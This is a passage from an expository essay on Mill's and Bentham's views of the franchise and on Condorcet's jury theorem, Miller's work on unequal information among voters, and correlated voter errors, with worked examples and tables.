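Mill expected power to make people more selfish and more short-sighted. He argued that people who can do as they like lose the habit of looking ahead, even to consequences for themselves. He therefore thought it a mistake to predict how labourers would behave with all the power from their moderation when they had none. He also expected a ruling majority to believe it was acting justly. In 1838 he had praised Bentham for exposing "interest-begotten prejudice", the tendency to treat following one's own interest as a duty, and he now expected the majority to show it too. He noted that many people who were neither fools nor villains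 had already persuaded themselves that it was fair to repudiate the national debt.

Mill had little evidence of how labourers would use power. He cites the practices of many trade unions, though he adds that people might have slandered the unions. He also cites heavy local taxes in some large American towns, which he says fell wholly on the wealthier classes.

Mill's remedy was to keep any one class from having a majority. He wanted labourers and employers, each with their allies, to control about the same number of votes in Parliament. Most members on each side would follow their class interest, but a minority would care more about justice and the general good, and could join the other side to defeat a bad measure.

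Suppose that one member in five on each side votes for the general good, and that a Parliament of 100 is split evenly between labourers and employers. A measure that unfairly favours labourers gets 40 votes and fails. A fair measure that labourers want gets all 50 of their votes and 10 from the employers' side, and passes. If labourers had 70 seats, the unfair measure would get 56 votes and pass. If a share *d* of each side votes for the general good, an unfair measure fails as long as the side it favours has less than 1/(2(1 − *d*)) of the seats, which is 62.5 per cent when *d* is one fifth. The two sides therefore don't need exactly equal seats, but the scheme depends on this minority being right about what the general good requires.

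Mill also thought that ordinary elections could fail to give the majority its way. If every member wins an equal-sized constituency with 51 per cent of the vote, and 51 per cent of members then pass a bill, as few as 26 per cent of voters may have chosen members who supported it. Mill therefore backed Thomas Hare's plan for proportional representation. A candidate would need a fixed quota of votes, which could come from anywhere in the country. Each voter would rank the candidates, and a vote that the first choice could not use would pass to the next. Educated people who were outnumbered in every district could then combine their votes to elect some members, and Mill had high hopes for what those members could achieve if they got a hearing.

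### The competent judges

Mill needed a test to support his claim that some people are better judges than others of what is worth wanting, and he gave one in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, also published in 1861. He was replying to the complaint that a philosophy based on pleasure is fit only for swine. Bentham had held that one pleasure is better than another only if there is more of it. Mill thought that pleasures also differ in quality, and that the way to compare two is to ask people who know both. *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* quotes the passage where he says that one pleasure is higher in quality if these people would choose it even knowing that it brought more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that they were capable of enjoying.

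When the judges disagree, Mill takes the judgment of "the majority among them" as final, as quoted in *A Defence of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*. He is therefore willing to let a majority settle even a question about what is good, as long as all the judges know both pleasures.

Suppose a town of 100 people has to choose between a public library and cheaper beer. Thirty of them know the pleasures of both reading and drinking, and 20 of the 30 prefer reading. The other 70 have never enjoyed a book. If everyone votes for the pleasure he prefers, beer wins 80 to 20, although the competent judges, who know both pleasures, favour reading 20 to 10.

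Mill did not propose to decide elections by this test. It ranks pleasures, and a person who has enjoyed both poetry and beer has no special insight into the effects of a duty on corn, or even into whether the town will run its library well. Mill also held that a person may follow his own opinion in matters that concern only himself, even if someone else is much wiser, so the judges may tell a drinker that he is missing something but have no right to make him read.

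Mill's test has problems even when it is applied only to pleasures. He requires different levels of agreement in different places. *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (Gibbs, 1986) restates a version in which all or almost all of the experienced judges must decidedly prefer one pleasure. If the 30 judges split 16 to 14 in favor of reading, reading would win under majority rule but fail this stricter condition. A bare majority is also weak evidence that one pleasure is far better than another, though it might be enough to break a tie.

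A more serious problem is that people who know poetry well often choose the beer. Mill replies that many people lose the capacity for higher pleasures, and he doubts that anyone who remained equally open to both ever calmly preferred the lower. He may be right about some of them, but if preferring beer is enough to show that someone has lost his taste for poetry, the test can never favour beer. The 10 of the 30 judges who chose beer would be excluded, and the remaining 20 would all favour poetry. Mill needs a way to identify competent judges without looking at their preferences, and it is hard to find one in his account. The judges may also differ from other people in more than experience, as Elster suggested about people brought up in both town and country.

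Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, asked how the test could be consistent with Mill's view that only pleasure is good in itself. If reading is better than drinking but not more pleasant, something besides pleasure seems to make it better. One reply, which *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* attributes to Sturgeon, is that quality makes a pleasure greater, just as intensity and duration do.

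Readers also dispute how much better a higher pleasure has to be. One view, which Beaumont (2021) calls the lexical interpretation in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, is that the smallest amount of a higher pleasure is worth more than any finite amount of a lower one. A minute spent reading a good book would then be worth more than a lifetime of drinking beer. Beaumont accepts that other evidence may support this reading, but doubts that the passage supports it by itself. Mill's wording is more cautious, since he mentions only as much of the lower pleasure as the judges could enjoy.

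### What Mill kept from Bentham

Despite these doubts, Mill wanted nearly every adult to have a vote. In the third chapter of *Considerations* he says that people's rights and interests are safe only when they are able and willing to stand up for them. This is Bentham's case for the vote, but Mill says it holds even if rulers are not selfish. He thought the Parliament of his day sincerely wished to do its duty by the working classes, but that hardly any member ever looked at a question as a working man would. Nearly every leading member was convinced that employers were entirely in the right about strikes, and Mill thought that anyone who had studied the subject knew this was wrong. A labourer knows things about a strike that his employer does not, even though he may be wrong about what it will achieve.

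Mill applied the argument to women as well, whereas his father, James Mill, had held that women's fathers and husbands could represent them. Sex, he wrote, is as irrelevant to political rights as height or hair colour. He argued that, if anything, women need the vote more than men, because they are physically weaker and so depend more on the law for protection.

Mill also wanted to extend the vote because he thought it would improve people's judgment. A manual labourer does the same work every day and meets few new ideas. Mill argued that political discussion teaches him that distant events affect even his personal interests, and that acting with others teaches him to care about his fellow citizens. People without votes miss most of this, because nobody needs to persuade them. Mill compared them to the audience in a courtroom, where the lawyers address their arguments to the jury. If he was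 right, lacking the vote causes some of the ignorance that people cite as a reason to withhold it.

For evidence, Mill relies on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French author of *Democracy in America*, who had connected Americans' patriotism and cultivated intelligence with their democratic institutions. But Mill also says that the northern United States was probably the only place where the whole people had access to instruction in subjects such as history and geography, so schools may explain some of what he credits to voting. He also says that middle-class women knew and cared less about politics than their husbands and brothers. This comparison is better in one way, because the women and men lived in the same households, but their education had usually differed too.

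Mill expected the improvement to continue only up to a point as people gained power. He argued that people who hold all the power no longer need to reason with anyone and lose patience with those who tell them they are wrong. He thought people learn best when they have enough power to make reason prevail but not enough to override it.

### Where the two disagree

Mill and Bentham are closer than they may seem on whether voters know their own interests. Both thought that people can misjudge their interests but still guard them better than anyone else would. Both also wanted some test of literacy, at least when Bentham made his proposals of 1809. Mill would have had each applicant copy an English sentence and do a simple sum in front of the registrar. They differed over the direction of voters' mistakes. Bentham hoped that publicity and education would correct them, whereas Mill expected a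 class in power to favour its immediate interests even when it had the facts.

Bentham and Mill disagree more sharply about whether judgment can be ranked. Bentham wanted ministers to influence the Commons only by persuasion. Mill thought that when two people share an interest in a question and one knows more about it, the better-informed person's opinion is worth more and should count for more. He accepted that nobody can reliably say which of two individuals is wiser, but thought one could compare large groups fairly well by education or occupation. He therefore proposed extra votes for the better educated and called equal voting wrong in principle.

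Mill's own remarks on strikes show the difficulty with this. Members of Parliament were better educated than most labourers, but he thought nearly all the leading members judged strikes superficially because they saw them only from the employers' side. A group may be better informed on average and still be worse at judging a dispute in which it has a stake.

Bentham and Mill also disagree about what a vote is for. Bentham wanted people to be able to protect their own happiness. *What justifies electoral voice?* explains that, for Mill, a voter holds the vote in trust for the public and should use it for what he thinks right, even against his own interest. A man who correctly sees that a tax will cost him money knows enough to cast a self-interested vote. To vote as Mill wants, he must also work out how the tax will affect everyone else, which is much harder.

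### Whether Mill's reasons fit together

Mill wrote that each person's opinion should count "at its worth, though not at more than its worth". On that principle, someone whose opinion is worth nothing should apparently have no vote, and someone who is systematically wrong does harm by voting. Yet Mill also called it a personal injustice to deny anyone a voice, unless this was necessary to prevent greater evils. He said that people are right to feel insulted at being made nobodies, but that only a fool would mind having less influence than someone wiser. David Brink, whom Turner quotes, asks why counting for nothing should be such an insult if counting for less than other people is no insult at all.

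Dennis Thompson traced the tension to the principle of participation, which calls for equal votes, and the principle of competence, which calls for unequal influence. He thought Mill could have kept votes equal and relied on citizens to give more weight to competent people in discussion. Helen McCabe defends the extra votes by pointing out that Mill meant them to serve everyone, so people with fewer votes would have no cause to object. Turner finds this persuasive but says it doesn't explain why an incompetent person should have even one vote. The educational value of voting doesn't explain this either, because Mill says the injustice of exclusion is independent of that benefit.

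Turner's own solution is that Mill saw two purposes for the vote. Voters influence policy, which takes competence, and they tell Parliament what their interests are and how things look from their position, which nobody else can do as well as they can. On this reading, everyone needs one vote to be heard, and more competent people get extra votes because they are more likely to choose good policies. A person with no vote can reasonably feel insulted, because nobody has thought her interests worth asking about.

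This fits Mill's remarks on strikes very well. It fits less well with his argument that rulers have to consider the interests of people who can vote, but can choose whether to consider anyone else's. In that argument, the vote protects people partly by giving rulers a reason to fear them, as Bentham had said. Parliament also learns very little about a voter's life from a ballot paper. Hare's plan would help by giving more voters a member of their own choosing to speak for them, but Parliament could listen to the labourers' members and still vote against them every time. Mill's safeguard was that the educated must never have enough extra votes to outweigh the rest of the community.

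## How majority voting cancels independent errors

Mill expected labourers to make the same mistakes because they lived and thought alike. But if voters make their mistakes independently, a large group can be far more reliable than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, proved this in 1785. Owen, Grofman and Feld write in *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet* that his jury theorem was then "lost" for most of the twentieth century.

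Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, such as a jury deciding whether to convict. One option is correct, and the vote does not determine which. His competence premise is that every voter has the same probability *p* of picking the correct option, and that *p* is greater than one half. His independence premise is that one voter being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is right. If both premises hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and in a very large group it is almost certain to be right.

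The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. By the law of large numbers, the share of heads in a long run of independent tosses is almost certain to be close to the coin's probability of landing heads. In the same way, the share of correct votes in a large group is almost certain to be close to *p*. Since *p* is above one half, a share close enough to *p* is also above one half, which means the majority is right.

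The size of the group matters because luck grows more slowly than the expected lead. Among 101 voters with a competence of 0.6, the expected number of correct votes is about 10 more than half the total, and chance typically moves the count by about 5 in either direction. Among 1,001 voters, the expected number is about 100 more than half, but chance typically moves the count by only about 15. The probability that the majority is right works out as follows:

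| Number of voters | Competence 0.55 | Competence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | 57% | 65% |
| 11 | 63% | 75% |
| 101 | 84% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The law of large numbers explains what value these columns approach, but not why they rise at every step. Suppose two more people join a group with an odd number of voters. They can change the result only if it was decided by one vote and they both side with the losers. If they are both right, they overturn a wrong verdict, leaving one more right vote than wrong ones. If they are both wrong, they overturn a right verdict, leaving one more wrong vote than right ones. The two cases can arise in equally many ways, but each vote is more likely to be right than wrong, so the newcomers are more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one.

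Voters don't all have to be equally competent. In a very large group, it is enough that they are right more than half the time on average, but adding less competent voters may make a small group less accurate. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time shared a decision with two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only about 79 per cent of the time. If she shared it with a hundred such people, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

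The majority can also be right when most voters know nothing about the question. *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, by the political scientist Nicholas Miller (1996), describes an extreme case called the "black and white" model, in which a fraction *F* of the group know the answer and everyone else guesses at random. On average, a share *F* + ½(1 − *F*) = ½(1 + *F*) of the votes are correct. If a fifth of the voters know the answer, 60 per cent of the votes are correct on average, the same as if everyone had a competence of 0.6. The random guesses roughly cancel out, so the voters who know the answer usually decide the vote. In a group of 101 where 20 know and 81 guess, the majority is right nearly 99 per cent of the time, slightly more often than if all 101 had a competence of 0.6.

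In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that it is rational for voters to stay ignorant, because learning about politics takes effort and a single vote almost never changes the result. The larger the electorate, the less reason each voter has to learn. Miller qualifies this argument by pointing out that, if voters' errors are independent, each voter in a larger electorate can also know less without making the majority less likely to be right.

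The accuracy that the theorem implies for majorities is hard to believe. In *Epistemic Perspectives on Democratic Participation, Freedom and Empowerment*, Ahissar gives the example of 650 representatives who each have a 58 per cent chance of being right. A majority vote among them would reach the right decision 99.997 per cent of the time. No parliament is that accurate, which is a reason to doubt that members' errors are independent or that members do better than a coin toss on every question.

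### One truth for each voter

Jurors all judge the same fact, whether the defendant is guilty. But a bypass can be good for one street and bad for the next, so two neighbours can vote in opposite ways and both be right about their own interests. Miller discusses an objection, which he traces to the economist Duncan Black, that political choices reconcile conflicting interests and so cannot be correct or incorrect. If that were so, Condorcet's theorem would not apply to elections.

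Miller's answer, first given in 1986, was to let the correct vote differ from voter to voter. He defines a voter's true interest as the preference she would have if she were completely informed, which is close to Harsanyi's informed preference. Her competence is the probability that she votes for the option that serves that interest. An election succeeds, in Miller's sense, when the winner is the option that would have won if everyone had been completely informed. Condorcet's theorem is the special case in which everyone has the same interest.

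Suppose that option A would serve 60 per cent of the voters and option B the other 40 per cent, and that everyone has a competence of 0.6. A gets the votes of the people it would serve who judge correctly, and of the people B would serve who judge wrongly. Its expected share is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Forty per cent of the voters are expected to vote against their own interests, but A is still ahead. With 1,001 voters it wins about 90 per cent of the time, and with 10,001 it almost always wins. As before, the law of large numbers keeps the share of correct votes on each side close to 0.6, so A's share of the total vote stays close to 0.52.

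A group with divided interests needs to be larger to be as reliable as one with shared interests. If all 101 members of a group have the same interest and each has a 0.6 probability of voting for it, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. If their interests divide 60 to 40, the option that serves the larger side wins only about two times in three.

The reason is that errors shrink A's lead. Let *M* be the share of voters whom the majority option would serve, and *M*\* the share it can expect to get. When everyone has the same competence *p*,

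*M*\* − ½ = (2*p* − 1)(*M* − ½).

*Individual Errors and Collective Performance* (Miller 1994), an earlier version of the same paper, gives an equivalent formula. When competence is 0.6, the majority keeps a fifth of its lead over one half, so a lead of 10 percentage points becomes 2. As long as *p* is above one half, some lead remains, but it may be so small that chance decides the result. If interests divide 51 to 49 and competence is 0.6, A's expected share is 50.2 per cent. A would then need about a million voters to be as likely to win as it is with 10,001 voters when interests divide 60 to 40.

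The philosopher Alvin Goldman reached a similar view of majority rule by asking what voters need to know. Baurmann and Brennan (2009), in *What Should the Voter Know?*, set out the argument of his 1999 book *Knowledge in a Social World*. Goldman thought the core question for a voter choosing between two candidates is which of them would produce better results from her own point of view. These results include employment, the cost of living, crime and the environment, and she may care about them for other people's sake as well as her own. If every voter knows the answer to her core question, a majority gets the results it prefers. Goldman also held that high but incomplete levels of this knowledge can make that outcome very probable.

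On this view, other political knowledge matters only as far as it helps voters answer the core question. A voter who cannot name her senator has not failed as a citizen if she can tell which candidate would serve her better. Goldman also cautioned that a shortcut such as voting for an incumbent because times have been good can mislead voters, since the challenger might have done even better.

List and Spiekermann (2016), in *The Condorcet jury theorem and voter-specific truth*, gave Goldman's thesis a mathematical basis by proving a version of the jury theorem with a separate truth for each voter. The electorate as a whole still has a correct result, but that result depends on the truths for individual voters, and therefore on who the voters are. Extending the franchise can change which policy a fully informed majority would choose, whereas adding jurors doesn't change whether the defendant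 is guilty. If only men vote and they all judge perfectly, the result is correct for that electorate but may be wrong for one that includes women. The theorem therefore doesn't support James Mill's view that men could represent women.

Goldman's core question is also harder to answer than it looks. Baurmann and Brennan point out that a voter would have to judge the candidates' skills, the resources they would have in office, the pressures on them and their characters. She also can't know at the start of a term what problems will come up or how she will feel about the results. It might therefore make more sense for her to look for an able and honest candidate, as Bentham's measures were meant to help her do. But voters don't have to answer the question well for the theorem to apply, because a voter with one useful clue and no misleading ones does better than a coin toss.

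### Unequal information

So far both sides have been equally competent. Suppose now that the 60 per cent whom A would serve have a competence of only 0.52, while the 40 per cent whom B would serve still have a competence of 0.6. A's expected share becomes

0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.472.

A now usually loses, even though voters on both sides are more likely to be right than wrong. A larger electorate makes A's defeat more likely. A wins about 4 per cent of the time with 1,001 voters and has practically no chance with 10,001.

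The voters in this example have an average competence of 0.552. If they all had that competence, A's expected share would be 51 per cent. Even if everyone's competence were 0.52, A would get 50.4 per cent and would win in a large enough electorate. The majority therefore loses because the minority knows more than it does. Raising only the minority's competence from 0.52 to 0.6 reduces the number of people who vote against their interests but makes the wrong side win.

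Miller's general condition covers all these cases. Let *p*ₐ be the average competence of the majority and *p*ᵦ that of the minority, both above one half. The majority's option can expect to win when

*M* / (1 − *M*) > (*p*ᵦ − ½) / (*p*ₐ − ½).

To win, the majority has to outnumber the minority by a larger factor than the minority's advantage over a coin toss exceeds its own. In the example, the majority is only 1.5 times as large as the minority, but it would have to be more than five times as large, because the minority's advantage over a coin toss is five times the majority's (0.10 against 0.02). At its current size, the majority would need a competence of more than about 0.567 to win against a minority with a competence of 0.6.

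The condition is easier to understand in the black and white model, where voters either know which option serves them or guess. A group's average competence is 0.52 if 4 per cent of its members know and the rest guess, and 0.6 if 20 per cent know. Suppose A would serve 60 voters with an average competence of 0.52, and B would serve 40 with an average competence of 0.6. Then between 2 and 3 people on A's side are informed, and 8 on B's. The guessers split evenly between A and B, so B wins. In this model, the side with more informed people wins, however many uninformed people are on each side.

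Miller concludes that inequalities in information endanger majority rule more than low information does. This weakens the claim, which Baurmann and Brennan attribute to Goldman, that democracy does better the more core knowledge there is. Complete knowledge guarantees the right result, but a partial increase in knowledge can prevent it. Even a very high level of knowledge doesn't guarantee the right result if the remaining errors all fall on one side. In the earlier vote of 100 people, the policy lost its majority because 10 of the 60 who stood to gain mistakenly voted against it, even though the other 90 people voted for their own interests.

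People who would lose their livelihoods under a policy have more reason to learn about it than people who would save a few pence. Miller notes that an intense minority can therefore be better informed and win. By his standard this is a mistake, because the other option would have served most voters better. But if the minority has much more at stake, its victory may increase total happiness, which is what Bentham ultimately cared about.

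### Miller's evidence

Miller's first data came from 127 multiple-choice tests he had given his undergraduate classes over about 20 years. For each test, he filled in an extra answer sheet for an imaginary student, giving the answer to each question that the most real students had chosen. When a right and a wrong answer tied for the most votes, the imaginary student got half a mark.

The real students got 61.7 per cent of the questions right on average, and the imaginary student got 86.6 per cent. It beat the class average on all 127 tests. It didn't usually beat the best student, whose score averaged 92.1 per cent, and its median rank was third.

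Miller found these large gains even though the theorem's assumptions did not fully hold. Some questions included a tempting wrong answer that attracted far more than its share of students, and when he reused those questions in later years, new students chose the same wrong answer. The imaginary student did well because such questions were not common enough to cancel its gains on the others. It also had an easier task than a majority has in a yes-or-no vote, because the right answer could win without a majority. If 20 per cent of a class know the answer to a question with four options and everyone else guesses, the right answer gets 40 per cent of the votes and each wrong answer gets 20 per cent.

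A test question has the same correct answer for every student, so these results are more relevant to Condorcet's theorem than to the version with conflicting interests. To study that version, Miller used interviews from 1984 and 1988 in the American National Election Study, a large survey of US voters.

Miller first checked whether people knew where the presidential candidates stood. In 1984 and 1988, respondents answered eight questions that asked them to place both candidates on scales for issues such as defence spending and government services, and on a scale from liberal to conservative. Miller counted a respondent as correct if she put the candidates in the right order, for instance by placing Walter Mondale to the left of Ronald Reagan in 1984. On average, 51 per cent of respondents were correct, 10 per cent had the order backwards, and 39 per cent saw no difference or gave no answer.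 On all 16 questions, more people had the order right than backwards, but only 15.5 per cent of individuals got all eight right in 1984, and 11.5 per cent in 1988. It helped that people who didn't know could say so, which kept the number of wrong answers low.

To bring in conflicting interests, Miller used respondents' own positions on the same scales. He first simulated a referendum on each question, in which everyone with a leaning voted for the side they favoured, and treated the winning side as the majority position. He then simulated an election in which the same people voted for the candidate they thought was closer to their own position. Someone who wanted more defence spending and mistakenly thought Mondale did too would vote for Mondale. People who could not tell the candidates apart either abstained or split evenly between them. If the election favoured a different side from the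 referendum, errors about the candidates had reversed the majority's decision.

On a typical issue barely 60 per cent of voters judged the candidates correctly, and the election agreed with the referendum on 12 of the 16 issues. All four reversals were among the seven issues where the majority position had less than 55 per cent support in the referendum. The table shows these four cases and two near-reversals, assuming that nobody abstained. It separates the loss the majority side would have suffered if both sides had erred at the same rate from the further loss due to unequal information.

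| Issue | Referendum support | Loss from equal error rates | Loss from unequal information | Election support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to minorities, 1984 | 54.3% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 48.4% |
| Government services, 1984 | 50.8% | 0.3 | 2.4 | 48.1% |
| Cooperation with the USSR, 1984 | 54.0% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 49.3% |
| Government services, 1988 | 53.9% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 49.6% |
| Aid to minorities, 1988 | 64.8% | 8.6 | 5.3 | 50.9% |
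| Cooperation with the USSR, 1988 | 58.2% | 6.6 | 1.4 | 50.2% |

In each of the four reversals, the majority side would have won if both sides had been equally well informed. It lost because the minority side knew more about the candidates, as we would expect from Miller's condition. The better-informed side was not always more privileged. On aid to minorities, its members had lower incomes on average than the majority.

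The two near misses suggest that majorities above 55 per cent are not reliably safe from reversal. On aid to minorities in 1988, a majority of nearly 65 per cent came within a percentage point of losing. Sixteen issues from two elections are also a small sample, and many respondents' answers were used for several of those issues. An earlier study by Kenneth Allen, which used a similar method on ten issues from 1964, found three reversals, roughly the same rate.

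Miller's simulated voters care about only one issue at a time. In a real election, someone who is wrong about a candidate's position on defence may still choose the right candidate because of her position on taxes, or vote for the wrong one out of party loyalty.

Miller also had to treat people's stated preferences as their true ones. He acknowledges that his respondents knew very little, and that some would have taken a different position on the issues if they had known more, but he couldn't tell from the survey who they were. His referendums therefore leave out the mistake that worried Mill when he wrote about taxes on machinery. A labourer who wrongly thinks that such a tax will make him richer, and who correctly identifies the candidate who supports it, would count as a competent voter. The simulations measure how well majorities get the policies they ask for. If errors about policies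 were as common as errors about candidates, and fell as unevenly on the two sides, the referendum itself could go against the majority's interests.

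## Why majority voting does not cancel shared errors

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are right more often than wrong. If they are wrong slightly more often than right, the same arithmetic makes large groups worse than small ones. If each voter independently has a 49 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote among 101 voters is right about 42 per cent of the time. This falls to about 26 per cent with 1,001 voters and about 2 per cent with 10,001. Miller's version of the theorem, in which voters' interests differ, reverses in the same way. If every voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the option that would serve the larger side gets less than half the votes on average, and in a big enough electorate it almost always loses.

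It matters a great deal whether voters' competence is just above or just below one half, but nobody can tell which from the result. Goodin and Estlund (2004) point out in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that a 60–40 vote in a large electorate fits two levels of competence equally well. Either voters are right 60 per cent of the time and the majority has the right answer, or they are right 40 per cent of the time and the minority has it. This assumes that one option is correct for everyone. If interests differ, a 60–40 vote could also come from people whose interests divide 60 to 40 and who all judge perfectly, or from people whose interests divide 70 to 30 and who judge correctly three times in four.

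Goodin and Estlund think the size of a majority can still help show whether it is right. After a 70–30 vote, voters' chance of being right must be about 0.7 or 0.3, and anyone inclined to trust fellow citizens will find 0.3 hard to believe. After a vote of 50.1 to 49.9, it is easy to believe that voters were right only 49.9 per cent of the time. But very lopsided votes are suspicious. If an electorate is 90 per cent white and 10 per cent black, and a racially charged measure passes by 90 to 10, the voters may have been following race instead of judging the measure. In 1964 about 98 per cent of the US senators who voted backed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised President Johnson to use force in Vietnam. Goodin and Estlund find it incredible that politicians could be right 98 per cent of the time on such a question, or only 2 per cent. They think the most likely explanation is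 that the senators all relied on the same biased source, the president.

### Why secret votes are still correlated

Voters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a panel of economists at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming. It keeps the economists apart and adopts the majority view. But they have all read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, so most of them wrongly say no. They may also share a mistaken theory of how to interpret the figures. Even weather that gave them all headaches could contribute to a shared error. Asking another hundred economists would not help much, because they would have read the same figures.

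Statisticians call influences like these common causes. If one economist is wrong, the figures they all use were probably misleading, so the next economist is more likely to be wrong too, which means their errors aren't independent. A secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's, but it doesn't remove common causes. Bentham's ballot would have protected a tenant from pressure by his landlord, but the same newspaper could still have misled them both.

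In politics, the news is an obvious common cause of voters' errors. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1988) found that statements by television commentators and supposedly nonpartisan experts were associated with large changes in public opinion. When arms-control experts said that a treaty would favour the Soviet Union, for example, the public tended to turn against it. Page and Shapiro generally defend the public's judgment, but they warn that officials often control or distort information about foreign affairs, citing the Gulf of Tonkin as an example. Following the news closely in 1964 could have made a voter more likely to be wrong.

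A little copying is enough to undo Condorcet's result. Suppose voters have a competence of 0.6 when they judge for themselves, but each follows the same commentator with probability *f*. When the commentator is wrong, the expected share of correct votes is 0.6(1 − *f*), which falls below one half once *f* is more than one in six. Then the majority in a huge electorate sides with the commentator, whether he is right or wrong. If he too has a competence of 0.6, a majority of a million voters is no more likely to be right than one voter. For voters with a competence of *p*, the limit on *f* is 1 − 1/(2*p*), a result that Dietrich and Spiekermann report from work by Boland and colleagues in 1989.

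### What a large electorate can achieve

We can restore independence by holding the common causes fixed. Given what the published figures showed in 2007, the economists' remaining errors may well have been independent, because they came from private causes such as a quarrel at home. But given those figures, most economists would be wrong, so they fail Condorcet's competence premise. If we instead average over many forecasts, including easy ones, the economists are probably right more often than not, but their errors are no longer independent, because misleading figures affect all of them at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Condorcet's theorem requires both premises to hold at once, which almost never happens in realistic cases.

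Dietrich and Spiekermann respond with a different theorem, which the encyclopedia calls the competence-sensitive jury theorem. It holds the circumstances of each decision fixed, so that errors are independent, and lets competence vary with the circumstances. It assumes that everyone is equally competent on any given problem, and that a competence of 0.6 is at least as common as one of 0.4, and likewise for any other pair equally far above and below one half. Larger groups are then at least as reliable as smaller ones. But as groups grow, their reliability approaches the share of problems on which voters are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are equally likely to be right or wrong.

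For example, suppose that the evidence is misleading in 20 per cent of cases, which gives voters a competence of 0.4, and helpful in the rest, which gives them a competence of 0.6. Their average competence is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

A huge electorate gets almost all the easy cases right and almost all the hard ones wrong, so it is right 80 per cent of the time. The table compares these voters with others who have the same average competence but make independent errors.

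| Number of voters | Independent errors | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 11 | 66% | 65% |
| 101 | 89% | 79% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

Whether voters share evidence hardly matters in a group the size of a jury, but it matters a lot in an electorate, because after the first hundred or so voters the rest add almost nothing. Better reporting that halved the number of misleading cases would raise the limit on the majority's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, which no number of extra voters could do. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore give education and public discussion an important role. On Condorcet's version, education seems unnecessary in a large electorate, and discussion may even seem harmful because it threatens voters' independence.

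Another of their examples shows that the assumption about how competence varies is essential. In it, half the problems are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are difficult, with a competence of 0.49. Individual voters are right 74 per cent of the time on average. But a large electorate gets nearly all the difficult problems wrong, so a majority of 10,001 voters is right only about 51 per cent of the time, and the government would do better to ask one person at random. The theorem doesn't apply here because competence is often 0.49 but never 0.51.

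Real elections may be closer to this example than Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem allows. Goodin and Estlund observe that people put a question to a vote because there is a good case on both sides. Voters might be excellent judges of most public questions and still do slightly worse than chance on the ones that reach the ballot.

Dietrich and Spiekermann also suggest that people won't stay worse than chance for long, because a voter who discovered that he was usually wrong could reverse all his judgments. But he would have to know which judgments to reverse. An economist who had been right about most recessions had no reason in 2007 to forecast the opposite of what he believed.

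Competence can also fall below one half because of how the options are defined. In Estlund's example, people vote between one exact bridge design, with two lanes, plants and no street lights, and any other bridge. Most people may reject the exact design even when it is the best, because it seems unlikely to be. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this is a problem only when one option is much more specific than the other, and that voters may still be right on average.

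### The miracle of aggregation

In these examples, all voters are equally competent on a given problem. A different defence of majority rule, the "miracle of aggregation", applies Miller's black and white model to elections. Random guesses cancel out, so informed voters decide the result. Caplan (2006) sets out this defence in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* before rejecting it. In his example, 99 per cent of voters know nothing and the informed 1 per cent decide the election. A politician who takes a bribe from a tobacco company loses no support among the ignorant, who have barely heard of him, but he loses the informed vote and therefore the election.

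Page and Shapiro examined 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once, and on 58 per cent of them overall public opinion moved by less than 6 percentage points. Other researchers had found that individuals' answers were unstable, so many of their changes must have offset one another, which seems to show errors cancelling. This is good evidence against the old charge that public opinion is fickle, but weak evidence that it is correct, because a shared error can be just as steady. If people overestimate crime by the same amount every year, the polls will not move. Page and Shapiro don't claim to know people's true interests, and they accept that the information people receive may be systematically biased.

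The miracle is fragile if the uninformed lean even slightly the wrong way. Let *F* be the share of voters who are informed, all of whom vote for the right option, and let *w* be the probability that an uninformed voter picks the wrong one. The right option's expected share is 1 − (1 − *F*)*w*, which is more than one half when

*F* > 1 − 1/(2*w*).

| Uninformed voters who choose wrongly | Informed voters needed |
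|---|---|
| 50% | any number, if the electorate is large enough |
| 51% | more than 2.0% |
| 55% | more than 9.1% |
| 60% | more than 16.7% |
| 75% | more than 33.3% |

Caplan's informed 1 per cent would be outvoted if 51 per cent of the others chose wrongly. The informed must also agree with one another for these figures to hold. If 10 per cent of voters are informed and they split 60 to 40, the option most of them prefer loses when 52 per cent of the uninformed vote against it.

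Even when the miracle works, it gives the informed a great deal of power. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes the political scientists Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson, who write that in the aggregate "the more politically capable citizens possess dominant influence". That is good for everyone if capable citizens share other people's interests. If they don't, Miller's problem of unequal information arises again, and the better-informed side can defeat a majority.

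Uninformed voters can also tend toward the right choice. People who have never read a budget can tell whether they and their neighbours have more money than last year. Berger and Sales, in *Testing Epistemic Democracy’s Claims for Majority Rule*, found that voters' beliefs about the US economy roughly followed the growth of incomes after tax, and that these beliefs affected their votes. They estimate that if voters had judged the economy at random, a different candidate would have won the popular vote in at least five presidential elections between 1980 and 2016. A clue that many voters share can therefore help as well as mislead. How much it helps depends on how far presidents are responsible for growth, which voters cannot tell from their own or their neighbours' incomes.

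### Rational ignorance and rational irrationality

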